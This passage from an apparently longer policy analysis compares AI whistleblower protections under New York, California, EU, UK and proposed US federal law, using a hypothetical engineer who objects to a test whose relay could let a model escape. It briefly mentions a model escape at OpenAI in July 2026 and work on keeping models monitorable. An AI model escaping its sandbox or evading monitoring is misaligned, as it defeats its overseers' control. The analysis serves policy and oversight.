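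On 17 September 2026, nine days after Coxon resigned, New York attorney general Letitia James urged people who knew of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes complaints through a confidential online portal. It can act on them under the RAISE Act and laws on data security and computer hacking, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. In November James announced a unit for enforcing AI laws. It appears to be the first state enforcement team in the country to work only on AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

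Anyone can send a tip to New York's portal, but doing so does not extend New York's employment law to other states. California's general statute would protect a Californian who used the portal to report a broken law, because it covers reports to any government agency. SB 53 protects warnings about lawful dangers, but in the text published by FindLaw, the only officials it names are "the Attorney General", meaning California's, and federal authorities. An engineer in California who reported a dangerous but lawful test through the New York portal would therefore probably have no protection, and would do better to send the report to California's Attorney General.

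### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that each member country writes into its own law. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Staff may also report directly to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general models, accepts anonymous reports online.

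The engineer would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken EU law or was very likely to. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from development, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The company could argue that this exemption covers Thursday's test. The engineer could reply that a duty to reduce the risks of development would mean very little if it began only at release. Under the Directive, conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule is a breach even if it follows the rule's wording, which gives the engineer some help.

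EU law protects a wider group of people than any of the American laws, but it may not protect this particular report. The protection is strongest where the AI Act imposes a clear duty, such as the duty to report a serious incident.

The Directive does not apply in the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. British employees rely on a 1998 law that protects employees who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one has broken a rule. The law sets no upper limit on compensation for employees dismissed for making such a report.

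### What the federal bill would add

Congress has often written whistleblower laws for one industry at a time, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would do the same for AI. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and protects reports about three things:

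1. A violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
2. A failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
3. A security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

The engineer could use the second of these without naming a broken rule or predicting $1 billion of damage. It requires a failure to respond, so the engineer has a stronger case once the manager has refused to have the relay checked. The third might also apply, because a relay that could let a model out might also let someone copy the model's weights, and the bill sets no minimum harm for a security lapse.

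American courts have experience with the phrase "substantial and specific danger" because a law protecting federal employees has used it for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about a police chief who had warned that too few officers were on patrol, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

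The engineer has a fairly good case by that test, because he or she can point to a named server, a test on Thursday and a one-in-twenty chance of an escape. Evan Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone concerns a much greater harm, but a court might well find it too general to be "specific". The bill would therefore do more for people who find faults in particular systems than for people who think AI development as a whole is reckless.

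Employees could report to a manager, to a colleague they reasonably believe has authority to act, to a regulator or law enforcement agency, or to any member of Congress. An employee whom the company punished for reporting would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

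No contract could remove these rights, and the bill rules out agreements that force employees into arbitration first. Arbitration is a private hearing that replaces a court case. It is often quicker and cheaper, but the evidence usually stays secret, so colleagues and regulators may never learn why someone lost their job. State legislatures can do little about this, because federal law generally requires them to respect arbitration agreements.

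Under the bill, employees must complain to the Department of Labor before they can sue. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from the airline law, which allows 90 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that the bill proposes a six-year timeframe, but that applies to the lawsuit. Someone who spent a year looking for another job before talking to a lawyer would probably be too late to file the complaint.

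LawAI has set out criteria for AI whistleblower legislation and thinks the bill meets almost all of them. AIWI also supports the bill, but would like it to cover more people than former employees and contractors. For example, the EU Directive protects a job applicant who saw something alarming on a trial project, but the bill would not.

### Eighteen months in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, said he had long worried that technology companies knew much more about the risks of their products than regulators or the public did (Senator Coons's office, 2025). The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection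 Act*).

A year later the bill had still not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a motion to begin debating the defence bill failed in the Senate on 14 July. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the overall level of spending. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

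In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it did not pass. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November, and nothing suggests that Congress had passed it by early December. The year-end defence bill remained a possible route, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AI proposal lawmakers were pushing hardest to add concerned chip exports. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help because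 half of the original sponsors were Democrats, but the new leaders will have AI bills of their own.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a rival draft with its own whistleblower protections. It would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models (Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*). They later split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) paraphrases Trahan's office as saying that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized". Depending on the final wording, this could cancel SB 53's whistleblower terms, and staff could lose a weak protection before they gain a stronger one.

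### Proving retaliation

A company that fires a whistleblower almost always gives another reason, so the outcome of a case depends heavily on the burden of proof, meaning who has to prove what and how convincingly.

Both California laws and the federal bill use a two-step test that is easier for employees to meet than the usual civil standard, which requires the person suing to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. The employee first has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning that it played some part. The employer then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the person anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which concerned the similar test under Sarbanes-Oxley, the Supreme Court held that employees do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

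Suppose the engineer reports the relay to California's attorney general, and three weeks later the company dismisses the engineer for copying a test log to a personal laptop, which the engineer did do. But the manager had complained in an email about "the business with the state", and two colleagues who copied logs had only received warnings. The jury concludes from the email that the report played a part in the dismissal. Overall, the jurors think there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer for the log alone.

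Suppose the jurors think there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer even without the report. If the company only had to show that this was more likely than not, it would win. If it had to show this by "clear and convincing" evidence, it would lose if that means roughly 75%, though courts don't attach a number to the phrase. If the engineer had to prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the report, the engineer would lose, because the jurors put that chance at only 40%.

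The EU goes further than this, because once an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to prove that it acted for good reasons. New York's statute gives employers a defence if they acted on grounds other than the report, and it does not contain the two-step test.

Anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove, because an engineer who used the anonymous channel would need evidence that the manager had guessed who made the report. An employee who expects retaliation might therefore be safer signing and dating the report, although doing so makes retaliation more likely.

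The two-step test could also help in assessing the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026. Mikita Balesni says he discussed his proposal on keeping models monitorable with a senior executive. SB 53 may have protected that conversation if he was a covered employee and reasonably believed that the new designs created a catastrophic risk. He would have to show that the conversation contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information.

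### Journalists and outside evaluators

Of the laws in the table, only the EU Directive protects people who go to the press, and only under certain conditions. They may speak publicly if they have reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They may do so immediately if they reasonably believe the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage. These conditions are more precise than the Right to Warn letter's requirement that other processes have failed.

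The American bill does not mention the press, even though it takes its danger standard from the law for federal employees, which protects some disclosures to journalists. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was removing marshals from certain flights. An AI engineer who told a reporter about an equally serious danger would have no such defence under the bill.

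There is a good reason to be stricter about AI companies, since a newspaper story about the relay would tell everyone, including hackers, that it existed. But that is a reason to require a delay or leave out technical details, as the EU's conditions partly do, not a reason for a complete exclusion. If an agency receives a report and does nothing for six months, the only further step American law protects is telling a different official.

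These laws also do not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports. OpenAI's contracts may permit staff to talk to an evaluator, but that permission does not give them whistleblower protection if the company later decides they said too much. Tomek Korbak could rely on SB 53 for what he told his managers, if it met the law's conditions, but not for what he told METR. Legislators could fix this by protecting reports to any evaluator the company has let in.

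### Whether the remedies are large enough

Ordinary employment remedies can be small compared with the equity an employee loses. Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for a year. The federal bill would double the lost salary, to $600,000. If the engineer also loses unvested shares that were worth $600,000 at dismissal and triple in value before the case ends, the shares lost are worth another $1.8 million. Reinstatement might restore the shares, and a court could add their value to the compensation, but the bill does not mention shares or the date for valuing them.

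The bill also forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which could cover a company that shut a former employee out of a share sale for going to a regulator. This protection would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo much, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and the bill protects only reports to officials and colleagues.

SB 53 is weaker still. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that it lacks proper remedies and a time limit for claims. California's usual three-year limit for claims based on a statute would probably apply. The lack of remedies is more serious, since SB 53 mentions legal fees and temporary court orders but not lost pay. The temporary orders could still be valuable, because a judge could put the engineer back at work while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the judge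 must consider the chilling effect on other employees.

None of these remedies would postpone the test, because whistleblower laws restrict how a company treats the person who objects but don't require it to accept the objection.

### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Employers worry that these laws will encourage staff to give away secrets or report dangers that do not exist. Mondaq warned companies that internal concerns might reach New York's attorney general "whether well-founded or not". Even a mistaken report can be expensive, because a company that expects an investigation may have to preserve documents, hire lawyers and question its staff.

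The requirement of a reasonable belief filters out some false reports. It protects the engineer who did not know that the network team had blocked the relay's outgoing traffic, but not one who had seen the block working and reported the danger anyway. The EU also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. Sincere disagreements between experts, in which both sides are reasonable and one is wrong, are harder to handle. A law that protected only those who turned out to be right would deter nearly everyone from reporting, since nobody knows beforehand whether they are right. Companies should accept some mistaken reports, which do little harm compared with an escape like the one OpenAI had in July 2026.

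Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The whistleblower bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that revealing a secret about a lawful test is unlawful and so not protected. Congress could close this gap by extending the 2016 exemption to the dangers listed in the bill. The EU Directive already treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions and the secret was necessary to reveal the breach.

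The bill also sets too few limits on who can receive secrets. It protects a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, but few of them have a secure place to keep the details or staff who could judge a flaw in a sandbox. A report about a security lapse may explain how to steal a model. It would be safer to name a few offices with technical experts and secure systems, and to let employees go elsewhere if those offices failed to respond. Governments would first have to hire the experts, and in late November 2026 New York's new AI unit was still advertising for lawyers.
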